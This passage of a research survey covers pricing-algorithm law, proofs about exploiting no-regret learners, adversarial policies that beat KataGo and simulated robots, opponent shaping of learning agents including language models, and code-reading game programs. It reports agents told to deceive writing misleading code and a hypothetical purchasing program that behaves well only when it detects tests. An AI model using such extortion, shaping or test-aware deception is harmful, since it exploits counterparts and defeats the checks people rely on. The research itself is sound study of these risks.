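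Recent state laws mostly address software that competitors share. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more businesses that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bars businesses from using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes antitrust cases harder to dismiss at an early stage.

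A repricer that many Amazon sellers use might fit California's definition, but using it would be legal unless it involved an agreement or coercion. The coercion in Brown and MacKay's model probably wouldn't count, because the fast firm only responds to its rival's prices and doesn't press the rival to accept a shared program's recommendation. A program that one retailer builds for itself, as Amazon allegedly did with Nessie, falls outside the definition.

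New York's laws are narrower. One, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from using software that combines data from several property owners to recommend rents. Another requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Neither covers a retailer that sets prices by watching its rivals.

A marketplace could deal with steering more directly by limiting how often sellers change their prices. But frequent repricing also lets sellers respond to changes in supply, and Musolff found that repricers lowered prices at first. The marketplace also may not want such a limit. Brown and MacKay show that a platform that wants higher profits for its sellers does better by letting some of them reprice faster than others, and that a platform that sells its own products benefits from being the fastest. Amazon both runs its marketplace and competes in it,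 as Google does in advertising.

Slowing down only one firm could raise prices. Brown and MacKay cite a study of gasoline retailers in which a legal settlement kept one company from quickly seeing and answering its rivals' prices. The study found that differences in speed raised prices. A limit that put every seller on the same schedule would avoid creating such differences, though sellers could still use slower versions of the reset.

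## Proofs about which learning rules can be exploited, 2012 to 2026

The fast retailer in Brown and MacKay's example earns the most by committing to a rule that rewards its rival for charging a particular price. In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found a family of similar rules for the *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard model of cooperation in game theory.

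### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, but in a repeated game each player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds.

Press and Dyson's *extortion strategies* look only at the previous round. One of them cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated and 7/26 after it alone defected. It always defects after both defected. Whatever the opponent does, the long-run averages then satisfy

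extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

If the opponent always defects, both players earn 1. If it always cooperates, it earns about 1.91 and the extortioner earns 3.73. A program that adjusts its behavior to raise its own payoff will therefore tend toward full cooperation, and the extortioner will gain three times as much as the program does from each improvement.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that simple strategies of this kind can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. Take the extortioner's probability of cooperating in the next round, and subtract 1 if it cooperated in this round or 0 if it didn't. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because otherwise its rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling forever. The four probabilities make each difference equal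 to

[(x − 1) − 3(y − 1)] / 26

where x and y are the extortioner's and the opponent's payoffs in this round. After mutual cooperation, for example, the difference is (2 − 6)/26 = −2/13, so the probability is 11/13. Since the differences average zero, x − 1 must average three times y − 1.

The strategy can also work on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computers. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

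An opponent can fight back by refusing to cooperate, which makes the extortioner lose three times as much as the opponent does. Two extortioners who meet soon defect in every round and earn 1 each. *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner does best by offering a fair split. According to Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, Dyson remarked that the only way to beat extortion was to come up with a new theory of mind. A program that learns only from its own past payoffs has no such theory, so it cannot hold out for a better offer.

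### Regret and mean-based learning

Later proofs deal with particular learning rules, which they classify by *regret*. Suppose a learner chooses an action a(t) in each of T rounds, and u(t, a) is what action a would have earned in round t. The learner's average regret is

R = (1/T) × [max over a of Σ u(t, a) − Σ u(t, a(t))]

The regret, R, is the gap between what the best single action in hindsight would have earned and what the learner earned. For any sequence of payoffs, a no-regret algorithm makes R shrink toward zero or below as the number of rounds, T, grows.

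A common example is *exponential weights*, which chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. In a simple version with payoffs of 0 or 1, it doubles the weight of every action that would have earned 1. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that a well-tuned version with k actions and payoffs between 0 and h has an average regret of at most 2h√(ln k / T) over T rounds. With ten possible bids, payoffs of up to $1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about three cents a round.

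The guarantee holds even if an enemy chooses the payoffs, but it does not necessarily protect the learner from exploitation. It compares the learner's results with what other actions would have earned under the same sequence of payoffs, so it doesn't account for better terms the other side might have offered in response to a different action.

Many popular no-regret algorithms, including exponential weights, are also *mean-based*, which means that they rarely choose an action with a clearly worse record than another. Let S(t, a) be the total that action a would have earned through round t. If

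S(t, a) < S(t, b) − γT

for some other action b, a mean-based algorithm chooses a with probability of at most γ, a number that shrinks toward zero as T grows. Anyone who can calculate the totals can therefore usually predict the learner's next action.

### A seller that gives items away and then overcharges

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) works out what a seller can gain from this predictability. In its main example, scaled here to 1,200 rounds, a seller offers the same buyer one item per round. The item's value to the buyer varies at random, being $0.25 in half the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, and only the buyer knows the value in each round.

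A fixed price of $0.25 would sell 1,200 items, $0.50 would sell 600 and $1 would sell 300. Each would bring in $300, and no other fixed price would bring in more.

Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $1. The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm and keeps a separate record for each value. When the item is worth $1, buying never loses money, so the buyer always buys. When the item is worth $0.50, the buyer gains $0.50 on each free item and later loses $0.50 on each one it buys for $1. Its recorded total for buying stays positive until the last round, so it keeps buying.

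When the item is worth $0.25, each purchase at $1 loses $0.75, three times what a free item gained. The record falls to zero around round 800, and the buyer stops. On average, the results are:

| Value to the buyer | Free items | Items bought at $1 | Seller's revenue | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 150 | 150 | $150 | $150 |
| $0.50 | 150 | 150 | $150 | $0 |
| $0.25 | 300 | 100 | $100 | $0 |
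| Total | 600 | 400 | $400 | $150 |

The seller earns a third more than it would with the best fixed price. Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop paying $1 for something worth $0.50, because the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary.

The seller can take nearly all of the $600 that the items are worth to the buyer if it offers more options. Each option is cheap for a while and overpriced later. The seller times these phases so that the buyer purchases in every round, whatever the item is worth to it, and ends with almost no profit. The same schedule works for any distribution of values, and the seller can set it before the first round.

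These schemes need a buyer that is willing to bid more than the item is worth, which is never sensible in an ordinary first-price auction. But the seller can still earn $350 from a buyer that never overbids, by setting a minimum bid of $0.50 for the first 400 rounds and $0.25 after that. When the item is worth $1, bidding $0.50 gains the buyer $0.50 each time from the start. Bidding $0.25 gains $0.75 each time, but only after round 400, so its total catches up only in the last round. Between round 400 and the last round, the buyer therefore keeps paying $0.50, twice as much as it needs to.

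Braverman and colleagues also designed a defense. In the example with free items, the buyer with a value of $0.50 would have done better to act as it did when its value was $0.25, and stop buying around round 800. An algorithm that also has no regret relative to copying its own behavior at lower values limits the seller to roughly the revenue from the best fixed price.

Simpler defenses have followed. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) and *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) independently showed that a broad class of basic learning algorithms can protect a bidder in auctions if the bidder knows how often each value occurs.

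### A game that rewards the leader for switching halfway

A learner can be open to this kind of manipulation even without private information. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* proved this with a small game, which Hartline's review also works through. In each cell below, the leader's payoff comes before the learner's. (The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.)

| | Left | Middle | Right |
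|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the leader loses 2. If the leader plays Down half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average, whether the learner plays Left or Right. The leader's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

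Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. After the first 500 rounds, the learner's totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so a mean-based learner is playing Left. Each round of Down then takes 1 from Left's total and adds 1 to Middle's. After 50 more rounds, Left has fallen to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Middle is still at −450, and it doesn't catch up with Right until the final round.

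The leader earns 2 in each of about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. As the 0.1 is made smaller, the learner leaves Left sooner and the leader's average approaches 1. Real mean-based algorithms switch more gradually, but in a long game the delay lowers the leader's average only slightly.

The learner earned 50 in the first half, lost 50 soon afterwards and then earned nothing, for a total of 0. No single action would have earned more, so the learner has no regret at the end.

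Theorists call an algorithm *manipulable* if there is a game in which a leader can average more than its Stackelberg value by an amount that does not vanish over time. The definition is based on the leader's gain, which can exceed the learner's loss. In this game, the learner would also have earned 0 if the leader had mixed Up and Down equally, but it lost the chance to profit from the leader's play in the second half.

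### How no-swap-regret learning blocks the switch

A stricter measure of regret detects the missed chance. *Swap regret* looks at all the rounds in which the learner chose a particular action and asks whether another action would have done better in those same rounds. If f is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, the average swap regret is

(1/T) × max over f of Σ [u(t, f(a(t))) − u(t, a(t))]

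Replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner 1 more in each of 450 rounds, so its swap regret was about 0.45 per round. A *no-swap-regret algorithm* makes this figure shrink toward zero as well.

Such an algorithm evaluates Right over the rounds in which it plays Right. The leader plays Down in those rounds, so Middle soon scores better than Right, whatever happened in the first 500 rounds. The learner then switches to Middle, and the leader starts losing 2 a round.

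Developers can build a no-swap-regret algorithm by running one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. Each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which its action is likely. The combined algorithm weights the copies' advice so that it is as likely to consult a copy as to play that copy's action. For a refined version, Hartline gives a bound on swap regret of 2h√(k ln k / T). With k = 10 bids, T = 10,000 rounds and h = $1, the bound is about ten cents a round, compared with three cents for ordinary regret.

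The proof that this protects the learner in any finite game of this kind takes only a few steps:

1. Sort the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let x(b) be the mix of actions that the leader played in those rounds.
2. If the learner has no swap regret, b must be a best response to x(b), because otherwise replacing b would have earned more.
3. The leader could therefore have committed to x(b) and received b as the reply. By definition, this earns it no more than its Stackelberg value.
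4. The leader's overall average is a weighted average of its results for each b, so it cannot exceed the Stackelberg value either.

In practice the learner has a small swap regret r, and the leader can earn up to the Stackelberg value plus C × r, where C depends on the game and can be very large. Suppose the learner chooses Left or Right, and both sides earn nothing unless the leader plays Up. When the leader plays Up, Left gives the leader 1 and the learner 0, while Right gives the leader 0 and the learner 0.01. The Stackelberg value is 0, but if the learner tolerates a regret of only 0.005 per round, the leader can average as much as 0.5. A learner whose regret shrinks only over many rounds may therefore remain exploitable throughout a short relationship.

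Some learners do not need the stricter algorithm. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* also proved that a learner with only two actions has no swap regret if it has no ordinary regret. The buyer in the free-item example also had only two options, but it was vulnerable because its value for the item changed and the seller could not see that value.

A learner may also do better without protection against manipulation. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. In the two-seller pricing example, both sellers similarly gained, at their customers' expense.

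Their own theorem supports no-swap-regret algorithms in a weaker sense, by showing that no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible leader and clearly better against some. Exponential weights fails this test in some games, but infinitely many algorithms pass it, so the theorem does not identify a best one for a developer to choose.

### What an optimizer can take in zero-sum games

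In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. An optimizer facing a no-regret learner cannot keep earning more than its Stackelberg value V per round in such a game, but it can collect an extra amount while the learner is learning. Its total over T rounds can be as high as

T × V + the learner's total regret

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) showed how an optimizer that knows the learner's update rule can collect roughly this much. The paper studied a family of algorithms that includes exponential weights. Each has a *step size*, η, which controls how strongly the learner reacts to new payoffs.

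A small step size η makes the learner slow to abandon bad actions. The optimizer can exploit this by repeating its safest strategy, and its extra gain is proportional to m/η, where m is the number of the learner's actions that are not best responses to that strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, m is zero because every action does equally well against an opponent that chooses evenly at random.

The optimizer can still profit there by alternating between strategies, so that the learner keeps favoring the best response to an earlier move. The optimizer's gain is proportional to η × T, so it grows with the step size η. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that this method works in most randomly generated zero-sum games.

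The learner best limits its losses over T rounds by setting the step size η near 1/√T, which makes the total loss proportional to √T. Over a million rounds, the loss is on the order of 1,000 units, or a thousandth of a unit per round, times a constant that depends on the game. No step size within this family eliminates the loss.

Planning is also easier in zero-sum games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* shows that an optimizer can find a near-optimal plan in these games without randomizing. When the players' interests only partly conflict, computing a near-optimal plan is hard even if the optimizer knows both players' payoffs and the update rule. This difficulty gives the learner only limited protection, because a plan can be profitable without being close to optimal, and a simple plan such as switching from Up to Down halfway through requires almost no computation.

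### Private information and games with several stages

Swap regret is harder to define in auctions, which involve private information, and in bargaining, which involves several moves in sequence. Suppose a buyer's value for an item is either high or low, and it buys half the time in each case. It might be alternating between always buying and never buying, or between buying only when the value is high and buying only when it is low. A rule that replaces one plan with another could give different results for these two descriptions, although the buyer's average behavior is the same.

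In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called *profile swap regret*, which is the learner's lowest regret across all ways of breaking down the record of both sides' play. They proved that an algorithm is safe from manipulation in the games they studied exactly when this measure shrinks toward zero. Minimizing full swap regret would also protect the learner, but it is intractable in such games, according to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026).

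Efficient algorithms can keep profile swap regret low, even though computing it exactly from a record of play is hard. A developer could therefore install an algorithm protected against exploitation more easily than an outside auditor could measure an unknown algorithm's regret.

All these guarantees limit the optimizer to its Stackelberg value, but they don't protect the learner if that value is everything the learner has. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies a buyer whose private value stays the same in every round. Suppose the item is worth $80 to 40% of buyers and $40 to the rest. The seller's best fixed price is $40, so a buyer who values the item at $80 makes a profit of $40 a round.

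A seller that adapts can first charge $60 briefly. A no-regret algorithm soon buys often if the item is worth $80 to it and rarely if the item is worth $40. The seller then charges $79 or $39 accordingly for the remaining rounds, and the buyer keeps about $1 a round. Okumura proved that this method can take almost all the profit from any no-regret learner. A no-swap-regret algorithm has the same weakness, because a seller that knows the item's value to the buyer can commit to a price just below it.

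Some algorithms test each option for a while and then settle on one for good. The seller can exploit them more simply, by raising the price after they settle.

Okumura's own algorithm gives better protection. It first tries each option on a schedule that does not depend on its value, and records the terms it gets. It then looks for the best option, but permanently stops buying if the terms move too far from those it recorded. A seller that wants to maximize revenue then has to offer good terms from the start and keep them, which leaves the buyer at least the profit it would have made under the best fixed price. If the seller's policy is fixed, the algorithm learns almost as fast as any other.

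The threat to leave protects the buyer, so the buyer must be able to leave without losing too much. A firm with several suppliers could program its purchasing software this way, but an advertiser that gets most of its customers from one search engine would find it much harder.

### Several learners facing one optimizer

Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) showed in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that a marketplace owner facing many sellers' algorithms at once can sometimes manipulate them as a group, even if each has no swap regret.

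In their example, two learners each try to match the optimizer's choice of 0 or 1, while the optimizer earns a point whenever the learners' choices differ. If the optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, both learners choose almost evenly at random, so they differ about half the time. If it chooses at random with fixed probabilities, one number usually comes up more often by chance. Both learners then lean toward that number and agree more often, so the optimizer earns less.

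The proof guarantees a gain of only about six millionths of a unit per round. The example proves that separate protection can fail, but it is little help in estimating how much sellers might lose in a real market.

Learners can restore the protection by following a common protocol. Collina and colleagues designed one in which each learner calculates what the others should be doing and plays its part in a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If a learner's payoffs suggest that another has broken the protocol, it switches to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm, so it keeps its individual protection even if its competitors cheat.

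The main obstacle is computing the new equilibrium that the protocol requires in every round. Collina and colleagues proved that no fast method can give the same guarantees in all games unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The sellers could avoid this problem by privately sharing random numbers and acting as one player, but they may not trust one another, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share.

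### How much a real optimizer knows

Many of these proofs assume that the optimizer knows the learner's update rule, but some exploits require much less information. The halfway switch works against every mean-based algorithm. Braverman and colleagues' seller does not need to know how often each value occurs, and Okumura's seller needs a list of possible values and some idea of how quickly the learner adapts.

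An optimizer cannot reliably steer a learner if it knows only that the learner has no regret. Zhang and colleagues found two narrower cases in which the optimizer can steer the learner without knowing its payoffs in advance. In one, the learner gradually adjusts its strategy in whatever direction raises its payoff. In the other, the optimizer knows the learner's general update formula and step sizes, and can work out the payoffs from the learner's behavior.

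The assumption is most realistic when a platform supplies the learning software. Hartline notes that many online marketplaces offer algorithms to their participants. Google, for example, runs ad auctions and provides automated bidding, so it has access to both the update rule and the bids. A rival advertiser usually sees much less and must also distinguish one program's behavior from everyone else's.

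Real bidders resemble the learners in the proofs to some extent. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's search engine Bing in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning. But many algorithms would fit that description, and so would a person who adjusted bids sensibly.

The timing of the exploits is harder to reproduce. A seller that gives items away for half the game must know roughly how long the game will last and how far back the buyer's records go. If the buyer's software gives recent results more weight, the free items will stop influencing it sooner. If an employee notices the losses, the buyer may stop at once. An optimizer could try to learn such details by training a neural network against the opponent, but only if it has enough access to the opponent or a good copy of it.

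There is little evidence that platforms use such strategies. Braverman and colleagues mention only anecdotal reports that search engines change their minimum prices in auctions with a single bidder. Okumura points out that Yahoo raised its minimum price to ten cents a click in 2003 and still used that minimum five years later, and ordinary learning algorithms handle fixed policies of this kind well. However, a 2013 analysis of Amazon's prices for spare computing capacity suggested that the company usually did not set them the way it had publicly described. Participants often cannot tell whether a platform's prices respond to their own past behavior, so they have a reason to choose a protected algorithm even without proof that anyone is exploiting them.

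## Systems trained against a particular opponent, 2017 to 2026

An optimizer can find an exploit without being given its opponent's rule. It can train a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called *weights*, by playing the opponent repeatedly and keeping the changes to the weights that increase its payoff. Researchers have tried this against opponents whose weights stay fixed and against opponents that are still learning.

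### Simulated robots that fall over by themselves

A system trained against an unchanging opponent, such as the frozen copies of the Liar's Poker player Solly, has a fixed problem to solve. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained against frozen programs that controlled simulated humanoid robots. They considered a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop changing it.

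In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned through *self-play*, meaning practice against other programs in the same training run, and a normal blocker stopped it in 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker for less than 3% as many steps as the runner, letting it observe the runner's actions but not its weights. The new blocker won 86% of games. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

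The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the contorted blocker in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. The attack therefore worked by affecting what the runner saw. A blocker that lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the posture had to suit this runner.

Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they got another blocker that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner.

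### A weakness shared by several Go programs

These robots were not especially skilled, so their weakness might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but could not use the network's weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, and used the network to predict KataGo's replies.

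Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that did not look ahead, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched program with about 14% of KataGo's training computation, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. At ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move, the attacker still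 won 72% of 50 games.

Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They learned only to reach positions that KataGo misjudges, not to play Go well, and a person doesn't make the same mistakes. As in rock-paper-scissors, each attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker.

The second attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs from other developers. It still planned its moves as if its opponent would reply like KataGo. A human could adapt the method better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. On a public server, the same researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Other players later used the method against FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent.

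The automated attack was closely fitted to one program, but several programs shared the underlying weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop a method on an open program and then use it against a closed one.

### Three attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 search steps.

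Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design was the cause. They trained new attackers against each defended program:

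| Defended program | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from recapturing. The others all used variations of the ring, which look very similar to a human player.

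The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won 4% at 4,096. But training it took less than 5% as much computation as training the defender, and no defense stopped every new attacker. Training against a known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as the defensive training.

Tseng and colleagues suggest a defender that keeps updating while an attacker looks for weaknesses. The attacker would then have no fixed target, but an opponent can also exploit the way a system updates.

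### Steering an opponent that is still learning

*Opponent shaping* means choosing actions for their effect on what the other side learns. An ordinary or *naive* learner improves its results against the opponent as it is now. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that looks one step further ahead. It adjusts its own weights, θ₁, to increase

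V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected payoffs, θ₂ is the opponent's weights, and η is the size of the opponent's learning steps. Δθ₂ is the opponent's next update, which depends on θ₁, so the LOLA player can influence it.

In Brown and MacKay's pricing example, both firms charge 1 and earn 0.75 under ordinary competition. If one firm raises its price to 1.10, its profit falls to about 0.74, so a naive learner would undo the change. But the increase also makes a higher price more profitable for the rival. If the rival is a naive learner with η = 1, its next update raises its price to 1.05, and the first firm then earns 0.77. The rival also earns more, at the customers' expense, so shaping a rival's learning does not always exploit that rival.

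Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays each player −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged about −2 each. When LOLA met a naive learner, both did better than that, but LOLA gained more, averaging −1.28 to the naive learner's −1.54.

The basic method requires the opponent's exact weights, which a competitor would rarely have. The researchers also tried estimating the opponent's policy from its moves. With these estimates, LOLA players still learned to cooperate in a harder game where players collect colored coins, but less reliably.

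Later *model-free* methods do not need a formula for the opponent's updates. They treat the opponent's whole learning process as one long game and learn by trial and error which behavior earns the most over that game. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), such a program averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The program first copied the learner's moves, which taught the learner to cooperate, and later exploited that cooperation.

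Always defecting would have guaranteed the naive learner at least −2, which is more than it got by learning. Naive learners lack the protection that no-swap-regret algorithms provide in simpler games.

### What happens when both sides shape

LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is wrong when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant" because each player expects to shape the other without adapting in return. Even so, two LOLA players in the prisoner's dilemma averaged −1.04, close to full cooperation. Most learned *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Model-free shapers that trained against each other also learned to cooperate.

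*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) offers an explanation. Extortion pushes a learning opponent to cooperate, as in Press and Dyson's game. If both players extort but keep learning, each pushes the other toward cooperation, and the extortion fades.

This result depends on the mix of players. In the same work, groups with shapers escaped mutual defection only when they also included naive learners, which gave the shapers a reason to try something other than defecting. Rival developers do not normally choose each other's training partners, so they cannot count on having the right mix.

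### Shaping and training tests with language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied model-free shaping to two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model. One copy, the opponent, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after every five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gave each player 1 point per round, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the opponent 0.10. The shaper reduced its cooperation to a level that kept the opponent cooperating, then slowly lowered it further.

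The same method raised each player's average score from 1.30 to 3.96 in a game where they had to coordinate on the better of two outcomes. The effects are clear, but the games had only two actions, and both players were the same small model.

Shaping of this kind requires an opponent that trains on its own interactions. Many language models also adapt to what they read during a conversation, while their weights stay fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained related models against a varied set of opponents and found that this temporary adaptation also made them vulnerable to extortion. Freezing a model's weights is therefore not enough to protect it from shaping. When both sides adapted, their pressure on each other again led to cooperation.

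Exploitation can also develop without anyone aiming for it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by ordinary trial and error in three games that mix cooperation and conflict. The models became greedy in all three. Agents like these could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, when it ran at low reasoning effort.

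The researchers got better results with *Advantage Alignment*, a shaping method that favors actions that help the other player after play has gone well and discourages them after it has gone badly. Agents trained this way cooperated with each other. When the researchers stopped training one of them and trained a greedy agent against it, the greedy agent failed to exploit it.

This defense held up better than those in Go, but Go is a zero-sum game, whereas in these games the defender could make cooperation yield a higher payoff than attack. The training also uses both players' payoffs, which competitors would not normally share. A developer can avoid this problem by training copies of its own model together, though the copies may not behave like a competitor's product.

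Larger models are not always harder to exploit. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in a hider-seeker game against an opponent that models how other players learn. As the seeker, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9, and the 72-billion-parameter version did worse, scoring −13.0. Qwen2.5 is an older model family, and differences in the test setup make the comparison imprecise.

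### Programs that can read each other

In most of these experiments, the players had to learn about each other through play or from the output of the other's network. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each side submits a program that can read the other side's program before choosing an action. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither side can earn more by replacing only its own.

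*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's simplest example, now known as CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With Press and Dyson's prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two CliqueBots earn 3 each. If one side submits anything else, CliqueBot defects, and that side earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even in a single round.

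CliqueBot would be awkward for separate developers to use, because a single renamed variable would end the cooperation. A more flexible program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit it, because a valid proof cannot be wrong about what the other program will do. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two DupocBots will both find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

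CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet with the same limit on proof length, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so CupodBot gets nothing. A program that cooperates by default can therefore be exploited even when it can read its opponent's code.

Programs that can read each other's code do not always cooperate, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. A modern AI system's policy is mostly stored in its weights, which are much harder to reason about than a short program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' policies.

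Language models can already interpret short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. The remaining errors matter more against a competitor, who could deliberately write code that is easy to misread.

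The researchers then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Over ten rounds, the agents could read each other's previous programs and revise their own. Agents instructed to deceive wrote misleading code but did not earn much more than their opponents. The researchers also ran a simulation in which successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over. In the coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximize their own payoff took over.

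These experiments suggest that readable policies can help when both sides can gain from cooperating. They also show that readability doesn't reliably favor honest programs. In a pure contest such as Go, neither side can gain from cooperating, and publishing a policy mainly makes it easier to attack. Between two sellers, the cooperation that readable code supports may be collusion against their customers.

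### Rivals that can only query each other's products

Most competing firms can test each other's products but cannot read the code or weights. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this limit can remove the benefit of program equilibrium. If each side can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither side randomizes are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that means mutual defection.

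A supplier might test a buyer's purchasing program on 1,000 small orders and find that it always pays on time. The buyer could still program it to default on orders above $1 million. The tests would deter this only if the program could not tell a test from a real order. Repeated dealings help because the supplier can stop selling after a default, but one large default may cost the supplier more than it earned from many small orders.

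Querying a product helps an attacker more than it helps a firm that wants assurance, because the attacker needs to find only one situation in which the product responds badly, while the firm needs to know how it will behave in every situation that matters. Gleave and colleagues found the runner's weakness from its actions alone, and the price-negotiation attacks in *Profit is the Red Team* needed only the resulting profits.

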